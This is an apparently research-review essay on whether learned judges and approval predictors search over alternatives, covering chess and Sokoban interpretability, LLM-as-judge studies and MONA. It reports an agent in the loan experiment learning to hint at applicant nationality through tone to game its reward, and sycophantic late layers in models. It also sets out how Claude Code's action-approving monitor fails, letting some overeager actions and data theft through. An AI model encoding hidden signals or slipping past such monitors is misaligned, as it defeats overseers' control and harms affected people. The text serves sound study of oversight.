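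A network with about 0.8 billion parameters learns to predict these averages from the camera images, the instruction and one proposed action. It makes five separate predictions for each action. When the robot is working, it no longer needs the simulator. The robot's model proposes several actions, the network scores each one, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. The score is the average of the five predictions, minus a penalty if they disagree and, in most of the tests, plus a small bonus if the model proposes that action often.

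| Test | Without the scorer | With the scorer | Other ways of selecting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, average of five language models | 38.1% | 53.5% | |
| Navigation, average of five language models | 36.6% | 49.8% | |
| 12 simulated handling tasks, model π0.5 | 62.7% | 67.8% | V-GPS 64.7%, TACO 65.3% |
| The same 12 tasks, model FastWAM | 77.7% | 79.7% | |
| 4 simulated handling tasks, model π0 | 38.5% | 50.7% | RoboMonkey 46.3% |
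| 5 tasks on a real two-armed robot, model π0.5 | 42.8% | 55.6% | |

V-GPS learns its scores from recorded data, TACO favours actions that resemble familiar ones, and RoboMonkey learns from preferences between actions. The advantage over RoboMonkey comes mostly from the cube-stacking task, and RoboMonkey did better on two of the other three tasks.

In one household test, the robot had to move a plate to a brown table, but the instruction also mentioned an apple on a sofa. Going to the sofa first made up 44% of the model's proposals, and going for the plate made up only 6%. The scorer, which evaluated each plan separately and without simulating it, gave the sofa plan −0.13 and the plate plan 0.29, so the robot went for the plate.

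For each of the first two tests, Xie and colleagues trained one scorer on proposals from a Qwen3.5 model and used it with all five language models, including GPT-4o. Success rose on average for every model. The scorer must therefore have learned something about the tasks, not only patterns in the Qwen model's proposals.

On the navigation test with one of the models, about two thirds of the improvement came from having a trained scorer and several proposals to choose from, and about one third came from the tree search. Success was 39.2% without selection, 50.8% with a scorer trained only on the results of the model's ordinary attempts, with no tree search, and 56.1% with the full method.

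Simulation alone was also not enough for the real robot, so Xie and colleagues adapted both the robot's model and the scorer using 500 demonstrations recorded on it. They then ran 250 trials with the scorer and 250 without. A gain of 12.8 percentage points over that many trials is unlikely to be luck, but they compared the scorer only with the unassisted model, so the result is not evidence that search-based labels are better than other kinds.

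### Approval that planning produced

Planning also supplied the ratings in MONA's grid-world experiment, in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. To find the well-behaved policy behind their approval signal, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, an algorithm that starts from the last step and works backwards:

V_t(s) = max E[r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s′)].

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is taken over every available action, so the algorithm compares all the alternatives at every step. The reward is 1 for the first box in the hole and −1 for each further box, minus 0.01 for each step taken. A situation from which the policy needs ten more steps has a value of 0.90, and one from which it needs nine has a value of 0.91. An action's approval is the value of the situation it leads to.

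So the overseer's side of the experiment searched over alternatives before training began, and the agent only used the stored results, like the tic-tac-toe player that reads its moves from a table. The experiment shows that planning can provide approval in advance. But the stored results cover the whole 4×4 grid, so it doesn't test whether a learned judge can score situations that the planner never reached.

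Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the table with learned judges. Two models estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to an intended attempt and to a cheating one, and Heath used the difference between these probabilities as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the planned approval. However, Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, and the original experiment used about a million. The agent may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how much worse a learned judge is than planned approval.

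The other two MONA experiments used no planning to rate actions. In one, a fixed language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, checked whether the agent's software tests were valid and correct. In the other, the same model rated how strongly the agent's summary of a loan application hinted at the applicant's nationality. Both ratings are absolute, and neither prompt includes an instruction to produce a better test or summary.

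In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on simulated outcomes. A second, unchanging copy of the model read the agent's summary and decided whether to grant the loan, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The historical decisions in the data favoured one nationality, so using nationality raised the score. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the overseer would not have wanted.

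A serious concern with distilling a search into an approval predictor is that the network learns to rate highly whatever actions score well in the search's simulator, whether or not the overseer would endorse them. The grid-world approval avoided this because the researchers planned with the reward they really wanted, which is easy to write down for boxes and a hole but very hard for most real tasks. The labels for an approval predictor should come from Hugh's search and reflect his judgment of what it finds.

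Hugh can't supply as many labels as the chess study used, though. At an hour each, its 15.3 billion ratings would take him about 1.7 million years. The robot scorer also depended on many labels. On household tasks with one model, it raised success by 14.4 points with all the search data, but by only 2.6 points with a quarter of it. Hugh would need AI systems to do most of the searching, or a predictor that learns from far fewer examples.

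### What the distilled judge still lacks

The chess network was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it should score only about 9% of the points against it. Doubling the network's size from 136 million to 270 million parameters added just 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap. Part of the gap may come from the network's design. Ruoss and colleagues point to a concurrent report on ChessFormer, by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, in which chess-specific networks outperformed theirs at similar sizes with less computation.

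Even a better network benefits from search, however. Adding search to Leela Chess Zero's value network raised its rating by 440 points, and AlphaZero gained 478. In most of the games that the distilled network lost to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the result. In one game, it strongly favoured a rook capture and rated its own side as better, while Stockfish ranked a knight move first and rated the opponent as better. After one more move, the network's score agreed with Stockfish's, so a little look-ahead would have corrected the mistake.

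Ruoss and colleagues also tested the small network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Its rating against other programs was 1539, down from 2054 in ordinary chess. The drop is only a rough measure because the ratings come from different forms of the game, and they didn't test the larger networks. But it suggests that new positions from ordinary games are much easier for the network to handle than a new kind of game. This supports a limited version of the first claim: when a situation differs enough from the training data, what the network learned from past searches may not be enough, and a fresh search becomes more valuable.

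Ruoss and colleagues say only that their network uses no "explicit search". Nobody programmed it to generate moves and compare them, and it produces each score in one pass through its 16 layers. But its input describes the whole board, which is enough information to work out the other legal moves and the opponent's replies. Training favors any internal calculation that predicts Stockfish's scores more accurately, and that could include a small search.

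## What chess networks compute before they answer

Finding out whether a network does a small search within its single pass requires examining the calculation itself, since pattern recognition could lead to the same moves. Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela).

Leela's network outputs a probability for every legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in the current position (the value). In tournaments, a search program uses both. The studies of Leela's inner workings switch the search program off and mostly examine the policy, so their evidence is about choosing a move. That evidence may not carry over to an approval predictor, which scores an action it is given.

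### Three tools for looking inside

The version of Leela in these studies is a transformer with 15 layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads copy information from some squares to others. Researchers commonly use three methods to find out what the activations are for.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations to test whether its choice of move depends on them. The experimenter runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered one, for example with a pawn removed. She then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network's preference for the right move drops sharply, the original activations held information needed to choose that move.

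A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations, such as where a piece will land two moves later. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, though the network may not be using it.

Ablation means setting part of the network to zero and measuring how much the output changes. Removing almost any part can change the output somewhat, so the result means little unless removing other parts changes it much less.

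### Moves that nobody has played yet

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied all three tools to Leela's policy output in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network only recognized promising knight moves, there would be no particular reason to expect it to keep information about h4.

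Leela does keep information about the later rook move, which is the third move in the line when each side's moves are counted separately. On average, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most sensitive of the unrelated squares would lower it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They set the one number that controls this link to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together did much less damage.

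Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the matching heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, the odds fell by at least that much in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to compute what the piece would do once it reached that square.

Finally, a probe read the destination square of the best move two turns ahead from the network with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe's own training can't account for all of that accuracy.

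These figures come from positions where look-ahead is unusually useful and one line is clearly best. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. So the study shows that a network can look ahead in one pass, but not how often it does so in ordinary positions.

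It also leaves open the question about rival options, because everything Jenner and colleagues measured belongs to a single line of play. They say they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

### Two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for that comparison in puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and then predicted one particular reply and one particular follow-up in each line. The lines also had to use different squares, so that patching could affect one at a time, and the winning line couldn't end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these criteria.

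With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because the patch interferes directly with one of the two candidate moves. But patching the square of B's *third* move often raised the odds of A's first move too. Leela's choice between the two first moves therefore depended on what it could do later in line B.

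Leela assigns the two candidate moves about equal probabilities, but one is actually worse because each puzzle has only one winning move. Even those probabilities differed enough to matter in half to two thirds of the puzzles. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each reported group after Cruz sorts them by the pattern of squares involved.

Another difficulty is that A's probability can rise even if Leela doesn't compare the lines until the last step. Leela gives each move a weight, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching halves B's weight and leaves A's unchanged, A's probability rises to 58%.

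The result is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along both lines, because B's weight fell when Cruz disturbed a later move in B. It is weaker evidence that the lines affect each other before Leela chooses a move. Cruz's results for the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found support the same conclusion. In positions with two lines, the head carried information from the third move back to the first within each line, but hardly any between the lines. It did link the two lines in some positions that Cruz composed by hand, where either of two first moves forced checkmate.

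On this reading, Leela scores each option and compares the scores at the end, roughly as Arthur's outer loop does, but in one pass instead of many. Leela also doesn't have to generate the options, because its output has a place for every possible move from one square to another, and a fixed rule removes the illegal ones. No such list exists for trips to Edinburgh, so a predictor would have to come up with the option of an overnight coach before it could evaluate it.

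Cruz accepts that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces around two squares favours a certain move. Patching either square would then change the output even if the network never worked through the moves in between. The study offers some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The same head responded to similar patterns of squares whether they arose in the first three moves of a line or later, which is more general than recalling memorized positions. Faint traces of the line were still detectable at the seventh move.

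### Finding the right move and playing another

Even if a network looks ahead successfully, its answer may not reflect what it found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out for each layer which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped there. In one puzzle, White can sacrifice the queen on c8 and then give checkmate. Two layers before the end, Leela gave the sacrifice a probability of 61.5%. In its final output, the sacrifice had fallen to 28.7%, behind a capture on a7 that loses the game.

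Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They repeated the earlier tests to see whether look-ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles, and found that it was still present. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's square still reduced the odds of the right move.

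One proposed explanation is a bias toward safe play, which Leela could have learned because it works in most games. The correct move began a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually played something quiet instead. To test this explanation, researchers shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and lost 129 that it had solved before. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

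This is strong evidence that the preference contributes to the mistakes, though Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements it. The final layer is still very useful overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the second-to-last layer 1670.

It is less clear how much look-ahead helped the earlier layers find the right move. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still ranked the solution first. When they cut the link from the third move to the first, the solution lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other links instead. They regard 29.9% as a minimum because the information can travel by other routes. But some of these solutions may have come from pattern recognition.

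Finding a search inside an approval predictor therefore wouldn't tell us what verdicts it gives. On a strike day, one layer might represent that a coach is available while a later layer defaults to approving the usual flight. Testing only the verdicts could also make the predictor look less capable than it is. Sandmann and colleagues mention reports of something similar in language models, where later layers replace a correct answer with one that agrees with the user.

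### Competing routes in a box-pushing game

The clearest case of competing plans inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a separate planning program. They found a plan in its activations that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a course of action.

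*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds that plan. Certain activations represent a direction of movement. If the activation for "right" is high on a square, the network will push a box to the right when the box gets there. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can form.

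To test how the network selects a route, researchers built a level with two equally good ones, down then right and right then down. Both routes were active at first. The connections between the two directions made each one suppress the other, and soon only the slightly stronger route remained. When the researchers set those connections to zero, both routes stayed active.

This goes further than Cruz's result because the two routes affect each other before the network produces an output, and because nobody gave the network a list of routes. This process comes close to a full search over alternatives, since the network generates options and keeps the stronger one. But the test of strength is fairly crude, because the network tends to choose whichever route connects to the target first, which favours short routes without measuring their length.

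The calculation also takes more than one pass. The network carries its activations over from one move to the next, and in a similar level it took more than one game step to settle on a route. An approval predictor that reads a proposal once and outputs a number doesn't have this extra time, unless its designers let it run longer.

### Choosing a move and scoring one

The chess and Sokoban studies all examine networks trained to choose actions. To choose well, a network must distinguish the best option from the others, so it is natural for training to produce some way of following several options. The chess results show that a network can do this within one forward pass, but not that a judge needs to do it to score a single proposed move.

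How much the two jobs differ depends on the overseer's rule. Leela's policy output is trained to match how often a search examined each move, and the search most often examines the moves it evaluates as best. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, a move's expected rating is the probability that it is the best one, which is close to what the policy output estimates. The evidence from Leela is therefore fairly relevant to a predictor of whether a move is the best one, but much less relevant to a predictor of absolute ratings, which isn't rewarded in training for following lines that begin with a different move.

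Sandmann and colleagues also recorded Leela's value output, which provides some evidence about scoring. They compared the estimated chance of winning before the player moved with the estimate after the correct move.

| Puzzles | Before the move | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output usually rated a position as winning only after the winning move had been made. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela had chosen. This supports the claim that judging a move is easier than finding it. But the comparison is biased in favor of judging, since Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because Leela had failed to choose the correct move. The value output was also applied to the position one step later, which amounts to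 a little look-ahead.

The left-hand column matters for the best-option test because a position's score can replace scores for the alternative moves only if it reflects the best move available, and Leela's score doesn't. For the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues averaged the chances of winning after each legal move, weighted by the probability the policy output gave that move. The result was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value output therefore behaves like V(s), which reflects the network's usual play, rather than V\*(s), which reflects the best play.

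A judge that used the value output as V\*(s) would be too lenient. In the forgotten puzzles, moves that gave the player only a slight edge led to an estimated 36% chance of winning. The judge would approve those moves because 36% is higher than the value output's 21.6%, even though the correct move led to 75.6%. The value output was trained on the results of games that Leela played against itself. Labels from a stronger search might bring the estimate closer to V\*(s), although a network could still miss the same sacrifices.

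None of this explains how the value output is computed. For the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the part that estimates future reward probably counts the squares on the planned routes. If they are right, that estimate relies on a planner. But this part shares its layers with the part that chooses moves, which needs the plan anyway, so a network that only scored proposed actions might not develop a planner.

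A better subject would be a network that takes one move and returns one score, such as the distilled chess scorer. Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela in design and strength, and so may have learned look-ahead or search. Cruz's method could be adapted to find out which, by giving the scorer a move, patching the squares of a line that starts with a different move, and checking whether the score changes. If the scorer only looks ahead from the given move, the score shouldn't change, provided that the altered position leaves that move's true value the same. A change also couldn't come from dividing by a total over moves in the last step, as it could in Leela, because the scorer has no such step. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all studied Leela, and none ran this test.

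## Language models as judges: whether they must solve the task first

A chess network returns a score without an explanation, so researchers must reconstruct the calculation from its activations. Language models that judge answers often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so readers can check whether it mentions alternatives. Developers use these judges to grade test answers, train other models and approve the actions of software agents.

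### From prompt to verdict

A judge's prompt usually contains the task, the answer to grade and instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template in which the judge reasons step by step and then gives a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The reasoning can influence the score because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. The score is an absolute rating, because the instructions don't mention any other answer. Other templates include two answers for the judge to choose between, or a reference answer for it to treat as correct.

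Judges are only sometimes instructed to solve the task themselves. For maths questions, a prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) includes the instruction to "work it out yourself and check". For advice, the same prompt lists criteria such as usefulness and sound judgment, but doesn't include an instruction to come up with better advice.

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner. It first reads only the user's request and writes a plan for evaluating answers to it. It then reads two answers, works through the plan and picks the better one.

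In one example, a user wants the name and type of a place described as a French pub called The Phoenix. The plan contains three checks and the judge's own answer, which gives the type as "French pub". Both candidate answers give it as "pub", so the judge marks both as slightly inaccurate. It prefers the one that doesn't add a location and a price range. The judge solved the task before it received either candidate, and its solution affected what it counted as a mistake.

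To train the judge, Saha and colleagues collected requests, each with one good answer and one bad one. For maths, the bad answer reached the wrong result. For general requests, it responded to an altered version of the request. The model wrote five plans for each request and worked through each plan eight times, four of them with the two answers in reverse order. The researchers then trained the model to favour the plans and reasoning that had led to the right choice, and repeated the process once with the improved model. EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, a test with about 3,000 pairs of answers, although it had no human-written examples of reasoning to copy.

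In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 22,000 similar pairs. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are objectively right or wrong (PPE Correctness) | 65.7% | 72.9% |
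| The maths questions in that test | 73.1% | 86.0% |
| Answers that people preferred (PPE Preference) | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Difficult pairs, correct in both orders (JudgeBench) | 48.6% | 60.0% |

The large model improved much more on questions with right answers than on matters of preference, though a smaller model with 8 billion parameters gained about four points on both. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the trained judges write out criteria, produce their own reference answers and recheck the candidates. The reward depended only on the verdict, so these steps presumably persisted because they helped. But the experiments varied the rewards and prompts without isolating the effect of the reference answers, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from solving the task first.

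### Whether the judge needs the right answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *No Free Labels*. They collected 1,200 answers from six language models to 200 questions, 40 about maths and reasoning and 160 about business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer right or wrong using a human-written solution, and Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the answers, first without a reference, then with their own answer as the reference, and then with the human-written solution.

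They measured agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. For example, if a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and chance would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the results for three judges grading one answer at a time, with margins of error between 0.06 and 0.12.

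| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly itself? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | No | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, these judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer. A human-written reference raised agreement on those questions to roughly the level on questions they could answer, so the main problem was that the judges lacked the right answer, not that hard questions are hard to grade.

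Giving a judge its own answer as the reference didn't help it much in either group. It did raise Phi-4's agreement over all questions from 0.27 to 0.47, which looks inconsistent with the small changes in the table. Phi-4 probably began to pass more answers to the questions it had got right and fail more answers to the questions it had got wrong. Other models tend to find the same questions hard, so this would improve overall agreement without making Phi-4 much better at telling right answers from wrong ones within each group.

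The benefit was clearer when the judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it couldn't, though the fall was small enough that it could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern. So solving the task first can help a good deal if the solution is right.

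A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers in the existing maths and reasoning test, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. In a separate comparison, deliberately wrong references reduced agreement from 0.46 to 0.21. GPT-4o answers that people had checked raised it to 0.61, not significantly different from the 0.69 with human-written references. Whether a reference is correct therefore seems to matter much more than whether a person wrote it.

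These models date from 2024, and newer judges can answer many more questions themselves, but developers still supply references. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna grades maths answers that an automatic matcher can't check, and its prompt includes the correct answer. A judge may still rely on its own knowledge when it has a reference. When *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced true references with false ones, judges often failed to follow the references that conflicted with what they had learned in training.

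References can also mislead a judge when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what judges could see. When checking whether text was faithful to its source, three judges averaged 57–59% accuracy across faulty and sound items without the source and 78–80% with it, where guessing would give 50%. For news summaries, showing the judge only a correct reference summary worked no better than showing it neither the article nor a reference. Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from the article. A judge that treats one good summary as the answer key will probably mark down other good summaries that differ from it.

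Similarly, a judge that plans its own trip to Edinburgh by train might mark down a proposed flight for differing from its plan, even during a rail strike. The day's timetable and the strike notice would help it more than a single alternative plan. Kumar and colleagues found that judges don't need much of this material. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, judges found 98% as many errors as they did with the whole source.

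Without such material, a judge's feedback can make answers worse. In another of their experiments, a system met 84% of the requirements at first, 70% after revising with feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and 87% after simply being told to revise. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standards they had set in advance. Their measurements are therefore better evidence than the theory of control they use to explain the results.

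### When judging is easier than solving

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between judging and solving. For facts, a model may recognize that Paris is the capital of France before it can name the capital unprompted. For computational problems, checking a solution may take less work than finding one. In matters of taste, a model may prefer better writing than it can produce, but there is no objective score for measuring this gap.

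Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on them. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and in most models this gap closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly.

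Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on real share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither produce the answer nor tell a true one from a false one. For somewhat better-known facts they could only judge, and for the best-known ones they could do both, though they never managed both for lottery numbers. The gap between judging and producing therefore depends on how much a model has been exposed to a fact, and it disappears at both extremes.

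In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of reasoning problems. They measured how much a judge would help if a solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. As the solver is allowed more attempts, accuracy approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The gain from using the judge is therefore its precision minus the solver's accuracy.

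Suppose a solver gets 60 out of 100 answers right. If the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, its precision is 54/66, or 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points over the solver's accuracy. If it accepts the same 54 right answers but 36 of the wrong ones, its precision is 54/90, or 60%, and the gain is zero because it accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers.

Judges improved more on mathematical and logical tasks than on other tasks. Better solvers also tended to be more accurate judges, so being able to solve a task seems to help a model judge it.

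On every task, models gained little from judging their own answers. A strong model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if that model or a related one had written it. Lu and colleagues also suspect that newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its answer while solving, judging it afterwards may no longer help, even though checking is still easier than solving.

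*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more encouraging result for very difficult maths. Three models judged each step of their own solutions, and on all but a few problems their rate of correct verdicts was higher than their rate of correct steps. This is fairly easy to achieve, however. If 70% of the steps are right, a judge that approves every step is also right 70% of the time, so a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones to score higher.

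GPT-4o also graded poorly on questions it had answered correctly, where its agreement with the analysts was only 0.46 without a reference. Selecting those questions makes the model look better at solving than it is, but the result still shows that a model can answer a question correctly and grade answers to it badly.

### Knowing the right answer and finding a better plan

A judge that works out the answer to a finance question uses it as an answer key. If the question has only one right answer, the judge can compare the proposed answer with its own and doesn't need to rank several good answers. Looking for other ways to reach Edinburgh is harder because the judge's own plan may differ from the proposal without being better. The judge has to score both plans, and to apply the best-option test it must also consider how good the remaining plans could be.

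There is good evidence that language models judge better when they know the right answer. Krumdick and colleagues changed only the reference answer and saw large effects, and both EvalPlanner and J1 produced judges that write their own reference answers. But none of these experiments tested whether a judge lists other acceptable plans to find out whether a proposal is the best one, so they give little support to the claim that judging requires a search over alternatives.

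The evidence does support the narrower claim that a judge without a reference answer may have to solve the question itself when the question has one right answer and no quick way to check it. Its verdicts then depend on how well it can solve the question, so harder questions need a stronger judge.

Training does little to encourage these judges to generate other answers, because both training methods reward them for choosing the better of two supplied answers. For general requests, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the request, so the judge can often identify it by checking both answers against the original request.

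Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores a single answer. Its reasoning was typically 300 to 400 tokens long, compared with about 500 for the version that compares two answers, and they attribute the difference to the lack of comparisons. So the single-answer version doesn't seem to generate several alternatives of its own to compare. But it wasn't instructed to consider whether a better answer was available, and a judge with that instruction might behave differently.

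Some of Davidson and colleagues' models judged facts without checking them against their own answers. The models learned an invented fact, then went through further training in which the answer had changed. They gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked whether each was correct, even though their instructions told them to reason first. A model that had answered the question itself and relied on the result would have rejected the old answer. A model can therefore judge an answer just by recognizing it, though these models would have judged better by solving the task first.

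A judge's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how it reached its verdict. In two cases described in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge named the key error in a student's proof but scored the proof too high. Researchers can sometimes get more information from inside the model. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that written scores vary between runs and cluster near the top of the scale. It proposes calculating a rating from the probabilities the model gives to each possible score, or using a probe to read one from the model's activations.

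A judge could therefore take a cheaper train into account without mentioning it, just as Leela can follow two lines of play in one pass without writing anything. It could also discuss the train at length and then ignore it when scoring the flight. A better test would be to pick an unfamiliar route, change only whether the train is running, and see whether the flight's score changes.

### A judge that approves an agent's actions

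Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that people would stop paying attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's system in which a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that this system was the default by August 2026.

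Many actions never reach the judge. Claude Code automatically allows edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Organizations can also set their own rules for blocking actions or asking the user, which Anthropic says take effect before the judge evaluates the action.

For the remaining actions, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve something dangerous. The judge checks an action against more than twenty default rules, such as those against mass-deleting cloud storage or sending private data to outside services. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorized the action.

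For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. Under the rules, the judge should block this because deletion is irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. The judge can decide this without knowing a better way to clean up the branches.

The standard is a set of rules that the judge applies to one action at a time. It resembles a threshold rating because an action passes if it is safe enough and the user has authorized it, though Anthropic doesn't describe a numerical score. The judge has to look ahead, since its instructions require it to consider what a command would actually do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script's contents. But neither the rules nor the stages of the decision involve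 comparing the action with alternatives.

The judge works in two stages. The first answers yes or no in a single token, without written reasoning, and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and can overturn the block. Anthropic measured the errors with a judge that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data theft allowed (1,000 artificial cases) |
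|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" means the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The second stage greatly reduced unnecessary blocks but let more dangerous actions through. This is partly a result of the design, because the second stage reviews only actions the first stage flagged, so it cannot catch any that the first stage missed. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases.

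In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the judge recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. A list of alternative actions wouldn't fix this mistake, because the judge misread what the user's words permitted.

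When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. The agent then searches for an alternative, which the judge evaluates separately. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

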